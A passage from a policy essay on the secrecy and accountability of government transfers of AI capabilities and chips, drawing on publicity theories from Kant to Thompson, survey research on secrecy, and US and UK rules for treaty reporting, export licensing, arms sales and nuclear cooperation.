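This gap is large when the states are the United States and China. The June 2026 order publicly cut off every American ally, and no ally could use that knowledge to defeat it. A weaker state with a similar plan might have had to keep it secret. Weak states therefore fail Kant's test more easily than the producer states whose decisions matter most here.

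It can also rule out plans that seem perfectly just. The encyclopedia's example is a police raid on the mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date. Surprise inspections have the same problem, because a data centre's operators could move forbidden training elsewhere if they knew when inspectors were coming.

The natural reply is to state the maxim more generally, but almost anything can be justified under a general enough maxim. Officials could easily publish the rule "Inspectors may arrive without notice at any site that holds transferred chips" without defeating its purpose, and site operators could even agree to it in advance. But few people would resist "officials should do what protects the country" either, though it might cover any of Kant's three examples. Kant did not say how general a maxim should be, so an official can often choose a wording that passes his test.

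The philosopher David Luban examined these difficulties in *The Publicity Principle* (1996). Among other things, he suggested looking at why publicity would defeat a plan, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers sound. The defeat is a sign of injustice only if people would defeat the plan at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Gangsters who would flee an announced raid have no such grounds, so their escape would not show that the raid is unjust.

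Suppose a producer state secretly gives another state an AI model for breaking into a neighbour's networks. If the neighbour found out, it would rightly repair its systems, so the need for secrecy counts against the transfer. Now suppose the recipient is a group of hospitals that want to repair their own systems. Publicity might again defeat the purpose, but only because criminals would attack before the repairs were finished, and that is no reason to think the transfer unjust.

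With this amendment, the test sorts AI transfers quite well. But to apply it, officials must already have a view about which reactions are justified, and they will disagree about the hard cases. For example, a neighbour that armed itself after learning of a transfer might be defending itself or preparing to attack.

### Bentham's publicity and Sidgwick's secrecy

An official could apply Kant's test alone, but the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted the public to watch officials. He called secrecy an instrument of conspiracy that should never be the system of a regular government. As Colin Tyler explains, Bentham thought citizens and civil society groups could not monitor officials effectively without freedom of information.

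Luban suggested that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make publicity more likely. An official who expects the terms of a transfer to be published has an added reason to think them through. But officials who know that outsiders can request their documents may stop writing things down, which would leave investigators with fewer records.

Bentham thought some things should be secret, such as ballots, because open voting could expose voters to pressure from private interests. An official who chooses which foreign companies get a model may face similar pressure from lobbyists. This might justify keeping that official's deliberations private, but it's a poor reason to hide the criteria, since applicants who could read them would have less need of personal contacts in the ministry.

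In 1874, the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested that some acts might be right only if they stayed secret, because other people would copy them in the wrong circumstances. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. A government that bans exporting model weights might reason the same way. If it believes that one exception would be harmless but ten would be a disaster, it might make one and hide it. Carnegie and Carson have a similar worry about publicising violations. But if the government also hides that it makes exceptions at all, nobody else can tell whether it has made ten.

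Philosophers still disagree about whether a sound moral theory must be one that people could openly teach and follow. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that this requirement begs the question against secretive theories and demands too much. Even if he is right about moral theories, a government may owe people openness because it claims the right to decide for them and to put them at risk.

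### Thompson's second-order publicity

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) offered a reply to the argument against secret transfers that doesn't rely on officials' private judgement. Democracies need publicity to hold officials to account, but some policies that citizens may want would fail if everyone knew the details. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* finds two arguments for secrecy in his work. The first is that secrecy is justified when it is necessary, which on its own gives wide discretion to whoever decides what is necessary. The second is that secrecy about a policy is justified when there is "second-order publicity" about the secrecy.

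Second-order publicity means that people openly debate and agree on the rules for keeping secrets, without seeing the secrets. For example, citizens need to have had the chance to debate whether the police may raid houses without notice, on what grounds, and who checks afterwards, but they don't need to know which house the police will raid tomorrow.

Even a refusal to admit that a secret exists can meet this standard. American agencies sometimes give a "Glomar response" to a request for documents, neither confirming nor denying that they have them, because either answer would reveal too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule allowing such responses is compatible with Kant's test as long as procedural checks exist and the public can discuss the legitimate grounds for refusal.

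Under second-order publicity, officials publicly justify the rule that lets them withhold their reasons for AI transfers. People at risk can then judge that rule, even if they can't judge the reasons for a particular transfer. This also helps with the problem of small risks, because a single public rule can cover all 200 transfers.

A government that publishes a rule but keeps the criteria secret does not always meet Thompson's condition. The American executive order of June 2026 is public, but its threshold for covered models is classified. People can still debate whether that arrangement is wise. But if the possibility of such debate were always enough to meet the condition, a law that said "officials may keep secret whatever they think best" would also meet it, and the condition would rule out nothing.

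A practical check is whether someone who knows only the published rule could describe a decision that would break it. Under the Biden administration's 2025 framework, they could easily do so, because treating a top-tier ally as a middle-tier one would have broken the rule. Under the 2026 trusted-partner system, outsiders can't describe a wrongful approval because the government has not published what makes a partner trustworthy. The choice of partners therefore lacks second-order publicity, even though the system's existence is public.

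The classified threshold is harder to judge, because people can debate the security reasons for hiding it without knowing the threshold itself. Keeping the exact level secret would seem acceptable if the government also published which kinds of ability count and what happens once a model crosses the line. The September request about AISI is much more clearly unacceptable, because no published rule provided for such requests and people had nothing to debate before the leak.

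Luban distinguishes three levels of publicity, from weakest to strongest: each person knows something or could find it out, people also know that others know it, and the public critically debates it. Thompson's condition requires something close to the third, but publishing the rule on a government website may achieve only the first.

### What third states can claim

Even an excellent public debate in the United States would leave out most of the people whom American transfers endanger. Sometimes a government is keeping the negotiations secret from those same people. *The Sound of Silence*, a dissertation on American negotiations over military bases abroad, argues that when leaders hide security talks, they are often hiding them from other states rather than from their own public. Voters at home might gladly support a rule that keeps such talks secret from foreigners.

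The recipient's neighbours have the strongest claim to a justification, because they would suffer the harm if the recipient turned the model against them, and they may have gained nothing from the transfer. They can reasonably ask the producer state for its reasons, for terms that forbid attacks on their networks, and for somewhere to complain if the recipient breaks those terms. They can't reasonably demand a veto in every case, because a hostile neighbour would use it to keep the recipient defenceless. Whether they should get advance notice depends partly on what they would do with it, as Luban's suggestion implies. A neighbour that would repair its systems has a better claim than one that would attack before the recipient finished its own repairs.

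The allies that Washington excluded in 2026 had a different complaint, which depends more on what the producer led them to expect. No country has a general right to another's best software, and refusing an ally doesn't expose it to a new attacker in the way that a transfer to its rival might. But if a government built its hospitals' defences around a model with the producer's encouragement, it can fairly ask for notice before losing access. It can also ask why another ally qualified and it did not. The producer can't answer convincingly without disclosing its criteria.

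Most states have no prospect of building frontier models, and many have no close alliance with a producer. Their banks and hospitals face many of the same attackers as those elsewhere. Need alone gives these states a weak claim to a tool that could also be used to attack others. They have a much better claim to the repairs, which a software maker can send to every user at little extra cost. Users have to install the repairs quickly, because attackers can study them to learn what they fixed. These states could also ask for a published way to apply for access, because a health ministry in a small country may not currently know whom to contact.

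Some democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision must have a say in it, which would entitle all of these states to more than reasons. For example, nearly everyone is affected by a decision on whether to give one more state a model that finds flaws in software running on billions of devices. The state might use the model to attack, but refusing would leave unfixed the flaws that its engineers would have found and reported.

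If a "say" means a veto, the producer needs everyone's permission both to transfer the model and to withhold it, and it will get permission for neither. Limiting vetoes to one per government would hardly help. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only about 14% of the time. If a "say" means a vote, it would need a world body to hold it, and none exists. Attackers could also learn from an open debate about the model's abilities which software to examine first.

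A more workable principle would be that people should have influence in proportion to what they stand to lose, and that all of them are owed reasons. The recipient's neighbours would then have more influence than a distant state that faces a slight extra risk. Giving everyone reasons is also much easier than giving everyone a vote, since a page of published criteria takes about as much work to write for one reader as for eight billion.

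### What the public accepts

*Why So Secretive?*, by the political scientist Rachel Myrick, tests whether people mind government secrecy. It reports three survey experiments run in November 2018, each with a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Respondents read about invented crises abroad, involving a repressive dictator or a civil war, in which the US government helped one side. Some versions said the government had informed the public, and others said it had kept the operation completely secret. Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

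| Experiment | What else varied | Effect of secrecy before the outcome was known | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Troops, or money and weapons | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2 | Whether more than 80% of the public opposed interference | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3 | Troops, or money and weapons; experts said secrecy would not affect the outcome | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

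Secrecy lowered approval of the government somewhat, but success mattered far more. In the first experiment, Myrick's estimates imply an average rating of about 4.2 for a secret success and 3.2 for an open failure. People minded secrecy most when it brought no advantage. She found no evidence that they minded it more when the operation involved troops or went against public opinion. When she repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people and told them the outcome from the start, secrecy mattered even less.

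A German experiment on trade and environmental talks is closer to a negotiated transfer than covert military action is. In July 2017, 2,575 members of the German Internet Panel, a representative survey, rated an invented agreement between the European Union and Australia on trade or the environment. Everyone who rated the same kind of agreement read the same account of its likely effects. Some were also told that the negotiators had published every proposal immediately, and others that the public had seen nothing until the results came out. Secret talks lowered the chance of a favourable rating by about 20 percentage points compared with open ones, for both kinds of agreement. People who believed they profited from globalisation marked the secret agreements down almost as much as people who didn't.

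The German respondents objected to closed talks even though the negotiators published the results, as in Wilson's compromise. Based on the bargaining models, that arrangement may still produce better agreements, but a government that chooses it should expect to lose some public support.

The two sets of findings are more consistent than they first appear. The Germans read only predictions about their agreement, so they were in roughly the position of Myrick's respondents before those respondents learned the outcome, when secrecy hurt approval most. AI transfers may leave the public in that position permanently, because their success can be harder to see than that of a covert operation that removes a dictator. If a transfer helps an ally repair its networks, success means that an attack doesn't happen, and a government that kept the transfer secret will have trouble proving that it prevented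 one.

Secrecy can also make people more trusting. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy in which people inferred that information was better because it was secret. In one, they gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that remarks by unnamed officials can raise support for military force by leading people to infer that it will succeed. The American official who explained the AISI request to Politico was also unnamed. The experiments suggest that a government can gain support by hinting at secret knowledge that nobody can check, though they don't show that this official's explanation persuaded anyone.

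Public approval or disapproval can't settle whether a secret transfer was justified. People may approve because the transfer happened to work, without assessing the reasons for taking the risk, or because the information was secret, without having seen those reasons. They may also resent a secret that protected them. And the people who approve are often not the people at risk. Myrick's respondents learned that no Americans had died and that civilian casualties were high, but the survey measured only what Americans thought.

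## Accountability to legislatures and courts

Voters can't punish anyone for a transfer they never hear about, so democracies leave much of the checking to legislators and judges, who can examine some secrets without publishing them. A small group of legislators meeting in private can hold a minister to account even if nobody else learns what they heard.

### What each kind of secrecy prevents

Accountability requires that people outside the decision learn of it, question the officials who made it, and have the power to impose a consequence, such as blocking the transfer, cutting a budget or overturning an order.

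Hiding the existence of a transfer prevents all three. Until Politico reported the White House's request about AISI, members of Congress had no reason to ask about it unless officials had told them privately. Legislators who know about an arrangement but not its terms can ask questions, but they have to guess which ones matter. Most members of Congress seem to be in this position with the White House's testing framework.

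When a government keeps its reasons for a decision secret, the main effect is that legislators can question the decision less effectively. For example, when a House committee asked in July about the order against Anthropic, it could not check the answer without seeing the government's evaluation of the risks.

Secrecy about whether a promise was kept protects whoever broke it, because nobody can penalise a breach they don't know about. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote when he lifted the order that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. There is no published procedure for Congress to find out whether the company has done so.

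Keeping the talks secret does the least damage to accountability, because a legislature that has the terms, the reasons and the record of what happened can usually judge a deal without knowing who offered what. The main exception is a favour one leader does another during the talks, which won't appear in the deal's text.

### Treaties, and agreements that are not quite treaties

Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat "as soon as possible", and requires the Secretariat to publish it. The only penalty for not registering an agreement is that its parties can't invoke it before a UN organ, such as the International Court of Justice. The League of Nations rule that Article 102 replaced was stricter as written, since a treaty did not bind anyone until it was registered.

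The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that registering an agreement late, or never, does not affect its validity. In that case, between Qatar and Bahrain, Qatar relied on minutes that the two countries' foreign ministers had signed in 1990. Bahrain replied that the minutes were only a record of a meeting, and pointed out that Qatar had been slow to register them. The court ruled that the minutes were a binding agreement.

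Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, states can't invoke an unregistered treaty before the International Court of Justice, but this penalty does almost nothing to deter most secret transfers of AI capabilities. Two intelligence services that share a model would never take a dispute about it to a court that sits in public, so they lose nothing by giving up the right to do so. Article 102 also covers only legally binding agreements. Governments can usually avoid it by signing a memorandum that describes what each side "will" do and creates no obligations, but they can't always be sure a court will treat the document as informal. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that minutes signed by Bahrain's foreign minister were a binding agreement, although Bahrain argued that they were not.

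Under Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must lay a treaty before Parliament and wait 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification in that time, a minister can explain why the treaty should still be ratified, which starts another 21 sitting days. The Commons can then vote against ratification again, and can do so repeatedly, without limit. If only the House of Lords votes against ratification, the government can ratify the treaty once a minister has explained why it should. Ministers may skip the procedure in exceptional cases, but not after either House has voted against ratification.

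The Act guarantees neither a debate nor a vote, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. The Act also applies only to treaties that are binding under international law and need a further formal step after signature. Parliament therefore has no right under the Act to see a memorandum between AISI and its American counterpart, or between two intelligence services. In 1924 Arthur Ponsonby, a junior foreign minister who had campaigned against secret diplomacy, promised to lay treaties before Parliament for 21 days and to inform it of other commitments that might bind the country to act. Parliament put the waiting period into law in 2010, but not the promise to disclose other commitments.

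### What American presidents must report

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Since the late 1930s, however, well over 90% of American international agreements have been executive agreements, which a president makes without a Senate vote, as Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) explain in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*. Presidents usually make them under authority that Congress granted in advance, but can bind the country before Congress knows that the agreement exists.

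Congress has settled for being told afterwards. It passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 after one of its subcommittees discovered agreements on military aid and bases that the executive had made without its knowledge. An amended version took effect in September 2023. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, sets three main deadlines:

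- An agency that concludes an agreement must give the text to the State Department within 15 days.
- At least once a month, the State Department must send the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of all agreements concluded in the previous month, with the legal authority for each.
- The State Department must publish each agreement within 120 days of its taking effect, unless an exemption applies.

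The amendment also covers some non-binding instruments for the first time. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the senior minority member of the Senate committee used this power in April 2025 to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people whom the United States had removed. The State Department sent the text the next month. The department has also reported a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

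The easiest way a transfer of AI capabilities could still escape these rules is through a non-binding arrangement made under the authority of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. The Act's definition excludes such arrangements, even if a committee requests them in writing. The exclusion is large, since the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by Hathaway and her colleagues, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*.

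Leaders can also avoid writing anything down. The Act requires officials to put the substance of a binding oral agreement in writing, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act has no similar explicit rule for non-binding ones. It would therefore not explicitly require a written record of the understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit in November.

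The Act also doesn't cover arrangements between the government and American companies, because the other party has to be foreign. The White House could therefore ask OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from a British agency without having to report the request, even though it affected an ally more than many formal agreements do.

Even an agreement that officials must report to Congress may never be published. American law exempts agreements that contain classified information or anything another American law protects from disclosure. Export control law protects information that the government obtains or supplies in connection with an international agreement. Officials could therefore argue that an agreement about licences for AI models is exempt from publication even if nothing in it is classified.

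### How well the American rules have worked

Hathaway and her colleagues tested the older version of the Act by suing for the cover memos that the State Department attaches to agreements when it reports them to Congress. They obtained 5,689 memos from January 1989 to January 2017, excluding those on classified agreements, and compared them with three databases of agreements.

The government's official public series contained only 31% of the agreements in the memos. A commercial database contained 83%, largely because the law librarian Igor Kavass had spent years collecting agreements and persuaded the State Department to send him what it was sending Congress. State Department lawyers told the researchers they trusted the commercial database more than their own. The researchers could find no text in any database for 605 agreements. Their lawsuit seems to have been the first public sign that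 nearly 300 of these, all unclassified, existed.

The government could have published far more of these agreements, as it did for a few years. From 2006 to early 2013, the State Department kept a separate website for the agreements it reported to Congress. Excluding 2013, when the site was nearly inactive, it contained about 94% of them. The site also showed that the department had reported about 40% of the agreements late.

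It is harder to establish whether officials also left some agreements unreported. The commercial database held 2,027 agreements for which the government produced no memo. Hathaway and colleagues read a random sample of 92 and judged that about half might have been exempt, for example because they were full treaties, non-binding or very minor. They concluded that well over a thousand apparently unreported agreements should have gone to Congress. But the State Department may have reported some of these and then lost the paperwork. It had misfiled the memo for the 2014 security agreement that kept nearly 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan. Either explanation is bad for accountability, because the department can't answer questions about records it can't find.

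Congress did little with the reports it received. Former staff members said they had no time to review them carefully, and none had checked whether the law cited in a memo actually authorised the agreement. Almost a fifth of the memos cited no law that could plausibly authorise the agreement, according to a shorter article with the same title by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2020).

The 2023 amendment has brought some improvement, but delays remain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, examined the first eighteen months under the new rules. Its report, *International Commitments* (2026), found that the State Department had reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late and had missed the 120-day deadline for publication about half the time. One agreement reached Congress about five months after officials concluded it. If that agreement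 had granted a year's access to an AI model, the recipient could have used nearly half of that access before Congress learned of it.

GAO's figures cover only the documents the department reported, so they can't show how many it left out. They also show little about the quality of the explanations. For every non-binding instrument published up to July 2026, the department gave the same legal basis, a general statement of the president's constitutional authority over foreign affairs. A legislator can't learn from that statement why officials thought they could make a particular promise.

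Congress has twice penalized the executive for reporting agreements late, by refusing to fund their implementation in 1988–89 and again in 2005–07, according to *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026). The number of memos peaked at 278 in 2007 and later fell. This might mean that the threat of losing funding worked, but the fall could also reflect fewer agreements or more non-binding ones. Hollis, who used to work in the State Department's treaty office, thinks officials have too little reason to report agreements without such a threat, because their careers depend on negotiating agreements and they get no credit for reporting them.

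A government that fails to publish documents as the law requires may now face another penalty, in court. The publisher of Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, has sued the State Department for publishing some documents late and others not at all. Judges have often refused to hear challenges to foreign policy because the plaintiffs had suffered no injury of their own. On 31 August 2026 a federal court in Washington let most of the case proceed, ruling that being denied information the government is legally required to publish is itself an injury. The ruling could help anyone who wants to enforce a duty to publish, but export licensing has very few such duties.

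### Why export licensing is more closed

The United States regulates most exports of sensitive civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's confidentiality clause requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications, licences, decisions on them and related information from the public. The Secretary can release any of this if he decides that release is in the national interest. A Secretary whose decision is criticised can therefore choose which parts of the file the public sees.

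The usual reason for secrecy is that a company applying to sell a machine to a named customer doesn't want competitors to know the price. That reason is weaker when the government uses the same law to decide whether whole countries can use a general-purpose technology.

Congress has better access than the public. The chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can demand information that the department has obtained under the Act, so the opposition doesn't need the majority's permission. Ordinary members can't do this. The committee can't disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The department might argue that it did not "obtain" its own analysis of a model's risks, although under another clause the section does not authorise withholding information from Congress.

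U.S. lawmakers recently added a duty to report on licence applications even when Congress has not asked. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires an annual report to two congressional committees that includes each application's customer, item, value and decision. But it covers only customers that are both on one of two restricted lists and in a country under a U.S. arms embargo. Congress would have learned from these reports about sales to certain Chinese firms, but not about the exclusion of allies in June 2026.

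Courts also have little power over licensing. For most government decisions, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge overturn arbitrary actions and makes agencies publish proposed rules and consider comments before adopting them. The export control law exempts the Commerce Department from both provisions. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the department's powers, but this is much harder to prove than that the order was arbitrary. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the department's listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company accused of using forced labour, because the company had not shown that the department had clearly exceeded its powers.

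Is-informed letters remove one of the few remaining checks, advance notice to Congress. The president must notify two congressional committees before any amendment to the export regulations and explain why it is being made. A letter to one company applies the existing regulations, at least in the department's view, so it requires no such notice. The June order never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If Lutnick had added the models to the public control list instead, the committees would have received an explanation before the controls took effect.

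Anthropic might have had a good case in court because, as Mayer Brown points out, treating a model itself as a controlled item was as new as treating remote access as an export. But the government lifted the order before any court ruled on it. A short order can do a lot of damage and end before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

The White House's testing framework gives a court even less to review. Just before the June order, an article in the online law journal Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require developers to get permits without a plausible basis in statute. But courts can act only if someone sues, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill has good reason to comply with a "voluntary" request instead. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework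 is voluntary in name only, which would make it a licensing system without applications, written refusals or appeals.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the framework is a control on transfers as well as a domestic safety measure, and the foreign affairs committees should ask about it.

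Developers also take on decisions that a licensing officer would otherwise make. Reddie notes that controlling the use of a model requires its developer to monitor users, judge their intentions and cut off suspicious ones. A foreign ministry that loses access this way can complain to the company, but the company doesn't have to answer to Congress for the decision, and the government can say it never made one.

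### How Congress reviews arms sales and nuclear cooperation

American law gives Congress a larger role in arms sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress 30 days before the government offers a large arms sale to most countries, and 15 days before it offers one to NATO members and a few other close allies. Congress can block the sale during that time by passing a joint resolution. By custom, the State Department also consults the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees before the formal notification, and they can delay a sale by asking questions.

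Congress's formal power to block arms sales by resolution is limited in practice, because the president can veto the resolution and an override needs two-thirds of both houses. The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, as President Trump did in 2019 for sales worth about $8 billion to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him. Even so, he had to defend the sales in public, and senators had to vote on them.

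Civil nuclear cooperation gets a longer review. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement before the United States exports reactors or nuclear fuel. The partner must normally accept nine conditions, including international inspection and an American veto over passing the material to anyone else. The president sends Congress the text and an assessment of the risk that the agreement will help spread nuclear weapons. The assessment may have a classified annex. The committees then have 30 days for consultation, followed by 60 days in which Congress can pass a resolution against the agreement. These are days of continuous session, so long recesses don't count. If the president has exempted the partner from any of the nine conditions, the agreement takes effect only if Congress votes for it.

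This procedure shows that a government can publish the terms of a dangerous transfer while keeping some of the grounds secret. It covers know-how less well, because American companies can share some nuclear know-how abroad if the Secretary of Energy authorises it, without a vote in Congress. In 2019 it emerged that Secretary Rick Perry had approved six such authorisations for work with Saudi Arabia and kept them confidential at the companies' request.

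### One transfer under every set of rules

Suppose an American intelligence agency arranges a $24.5 million deal that gives its British counterpart a year of served access to an American model that can find and exploit software flaws. The table shows who would have to know about the deal under each set of rules.

| Rules | When they would apply | Who must be told | When | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
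| UN Charter, Article 102 | If the agreement is binding | UN Secretariat, which publishes it | As soon as possible after it takes effect | Nobody |
| Case-Zablocki Act, binding agreement | If the agreement is binding | Congressional leaders and two committees; the public only if no exemption applies | In the next monthly report; publication within 120 days of taking effect | Congress, by passing a new law |
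| Case-Zablocki Act, non-binding arrangement | Excluded, if made under intelligence authority | Nobody | Never | Nobody |
| UK 2010 Act | If the agreement is binding and needs ratification | Parliament | 21 sitting days before ratification | House of Commons |
| US export licensing | If access counts as an export and needs a licence | Commerce Department; committees that ask | Before access begins; no deadline for Congress | Commerce Department |
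| US arms sales | If the government sells access as a defence article or service above the price threshold | Congress | 15 days before the offer | Congress, subject to veto |
| Section 123 | Never, since the transfer is not nuclear; shown for comparison | Congress | 30 days, then 60 days, of continuous session before taking effect | Congress, subject to veto |
| US intelligence oversight | Probably, as a significant intelligence activity | The two intelligence committees | "Fully and currently", including before significant activities | Nobody directly; Congress controls the budget |

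Officials could largely determine how much legislative oversight an arrangement receives by choosing its form. If the British and US agencies signed a binding treaty that needed ratification, Parliament could delay it and the US foreign affairs committees would receive the text. If they signed a non-binding memorandum with the same content, officials would have to inform only the US intelligence committees. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee might also learn of it, but it mostly examines operations after the event, and the prime minister can remove sensitive material from its reports before publication.

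Even if the government treated the model as a weapon, the rules for arms sales would probably not require it to notify Congress of this transfer, because they use price as a proxy for danger. In early 2025, the notification thresholds for a sale to a NATO member were $25 million for major defence equipment and $100 million for most other defence articles and services. The newer OpenAI model's median cost on AISI's Zero Energy network was $168 a run, so $24.5 million, which is below both thresholds, would buy about 400 attacks a day for a year.

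A review as long as the one for nuclear agreements would be too slow. Ninety days of continuous session can easily take half a calendar year, by which time attackers might have a comparable model and the ally's defenders would have lost their head start. The delay would be easier to justify for transfers of model weights than for access that the developer can end in a minute.

### The double black box

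The intelligence committees might therefore be the only outsiders who ever learn of the transfer. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they could judge it well. The outer box in the title is the traditional secrecy of national security work, and the inner one is the opacity of AI systems, whose workings even experts find hard to understand (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). In a review, Patel (2025) observes that national security agencies are racing to adopt AI and do most of this work in classified settings.

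Deeks writes mainly about governments that use AI to make or support their own decisions, such as whom to watch or attack. The inner box is a serious obstacle here, because an official may be unable to explain why a system picked out a particular person. A committee reviewing a transfer has an easier task, because it needs to know what the model can do and what the recipient might do with it. It can learn a lot about both without understanding how the model works, much as it can judge a missile from its test flights.

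Unlike a missile, a served model can improve after delivery. A developer may replace it several times during a year of access, and each version may have abilities that the last one lacked, as OpenAI's newer models did on Zero Energy. If the committee had approved access to an older model based on its test results, an automatic upgrade could have given the British agency a much more powerful weapon without anyone in Congress knowing. The committee would need to hear about new versions as well as new agreements.

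Defenders of the present system can reply that some overseers already see secrets. Members of the intelligence committees read classified reports, inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of American departments) can examine classified programmes, and judges can read classified evidence in private. In principle, the same people could read the test results that AISI and CAISI produce.

The right to see a document doesn't give anyone the time or knowledge to assess it. The staff members Hathaway and her colleagues interviewed were reviewing unclassified agreements in ordinary legal language, but nobody had checked the legal claims. To read classified agreements, they had to make special arrangements to visit a secure room. Test results for a frontier model would be harder to interpret than a legal citation, and few congressional lawyers could tell whether the testers had tried hard enough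 to find the model's full abilities.

The same staff members said they coped by relying on think tanks and campaigners to tell them which agreements deserved attention. Outside groups cannot do this for a secret transfer, so the committee loses its usual source of warnings when it has the least expertise of its own. In 2026 some warnings came from companies and allies instead. Anthropic announced the June order, and a British official confirmed the September request. If a transfer satisfied the developer and both governments, none of them would have a reason to disclose it, even if it endangered the recipient's neighbours.

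## Chip exports to the Gulf states and China

Chip exports should be easier for outsiders to track than access to a model, because each sale has a buyer, a quantity and a delivery date. Since January 2025, the United States has controlled AI chip exports in two ways, first through a published worldwide rule and then mostly through deals with particular states or companies. Both approaches can be judged by whether an outsider could identify the terms, spot a conflict of interest, predict the next decision and check what was delivered.

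### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered both chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) describes three tiers of countries: adversaries such as China and Russia could get no chips, about 120 countries faced caps, and 18 favoured allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, were exempt. The basic cap for a middle-tier country was roughly 50,000 of the day's leading chips over three years, though vetted data-centre operators could install more.

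The US government made the rule mostly in private, although its terms were public. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. The finished text went on display on 10 January, and BIS (2025) invited the public to an online briefing five days later, when the rule was already law. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) gives 15 May as both the deadline for comments and the date companies had to start complying. Outsiders could therefore read every country's rank but had no part in the debate over how to rank them.

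The ranking immediately split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and seventeen, including Poland, in the middle. American AI companies objected because they expected the rule to make them less competitive, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) reports that when the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, it listed among its reasons the damage to relations with countries relegated to "second-tier" status. A secret ranking would have offended fewer governments as long as it didn't leak, but governments that didn't know they had a low rank couldn't have argued for a better one.

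Two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it the next month, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It formally rescinded the old rule only in November 2026, as part of a new rule on renting computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes.

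For eighteen months, the published rule did not reliably show what the government would do. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule because it was still legally in force. There was also confusion about whether Chinese companies with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia needed a licence to buy advanced chips. Quartz (2026) reported that the non-enforcement policy may have let them buy without one, but BIS (2026) responded that a licence requirement older than the Diffusion Rule had covered such companies all along. If BIS is right, some exporters may not have known that the older requirement applied.

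### What the Gulf states received

Trump toured the Gulf the same week his administration dropped the rule. In Abu Dhabi he and his hosts launched the five-gigawatt AI campus, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. Saudi Arabia also announced large purchases. The governments publicised the investments and the size of the campus but did not publish a text setting out how many chips would go to whom and under what safeguards.

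The first approvals were much smaller than the reports had suggested. In November 2025 the United States authorised the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to Hindustan Times' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Two senior Democrats put the combined value at about $1 billion in a letter published by Rep. Gregory Meeks's office.

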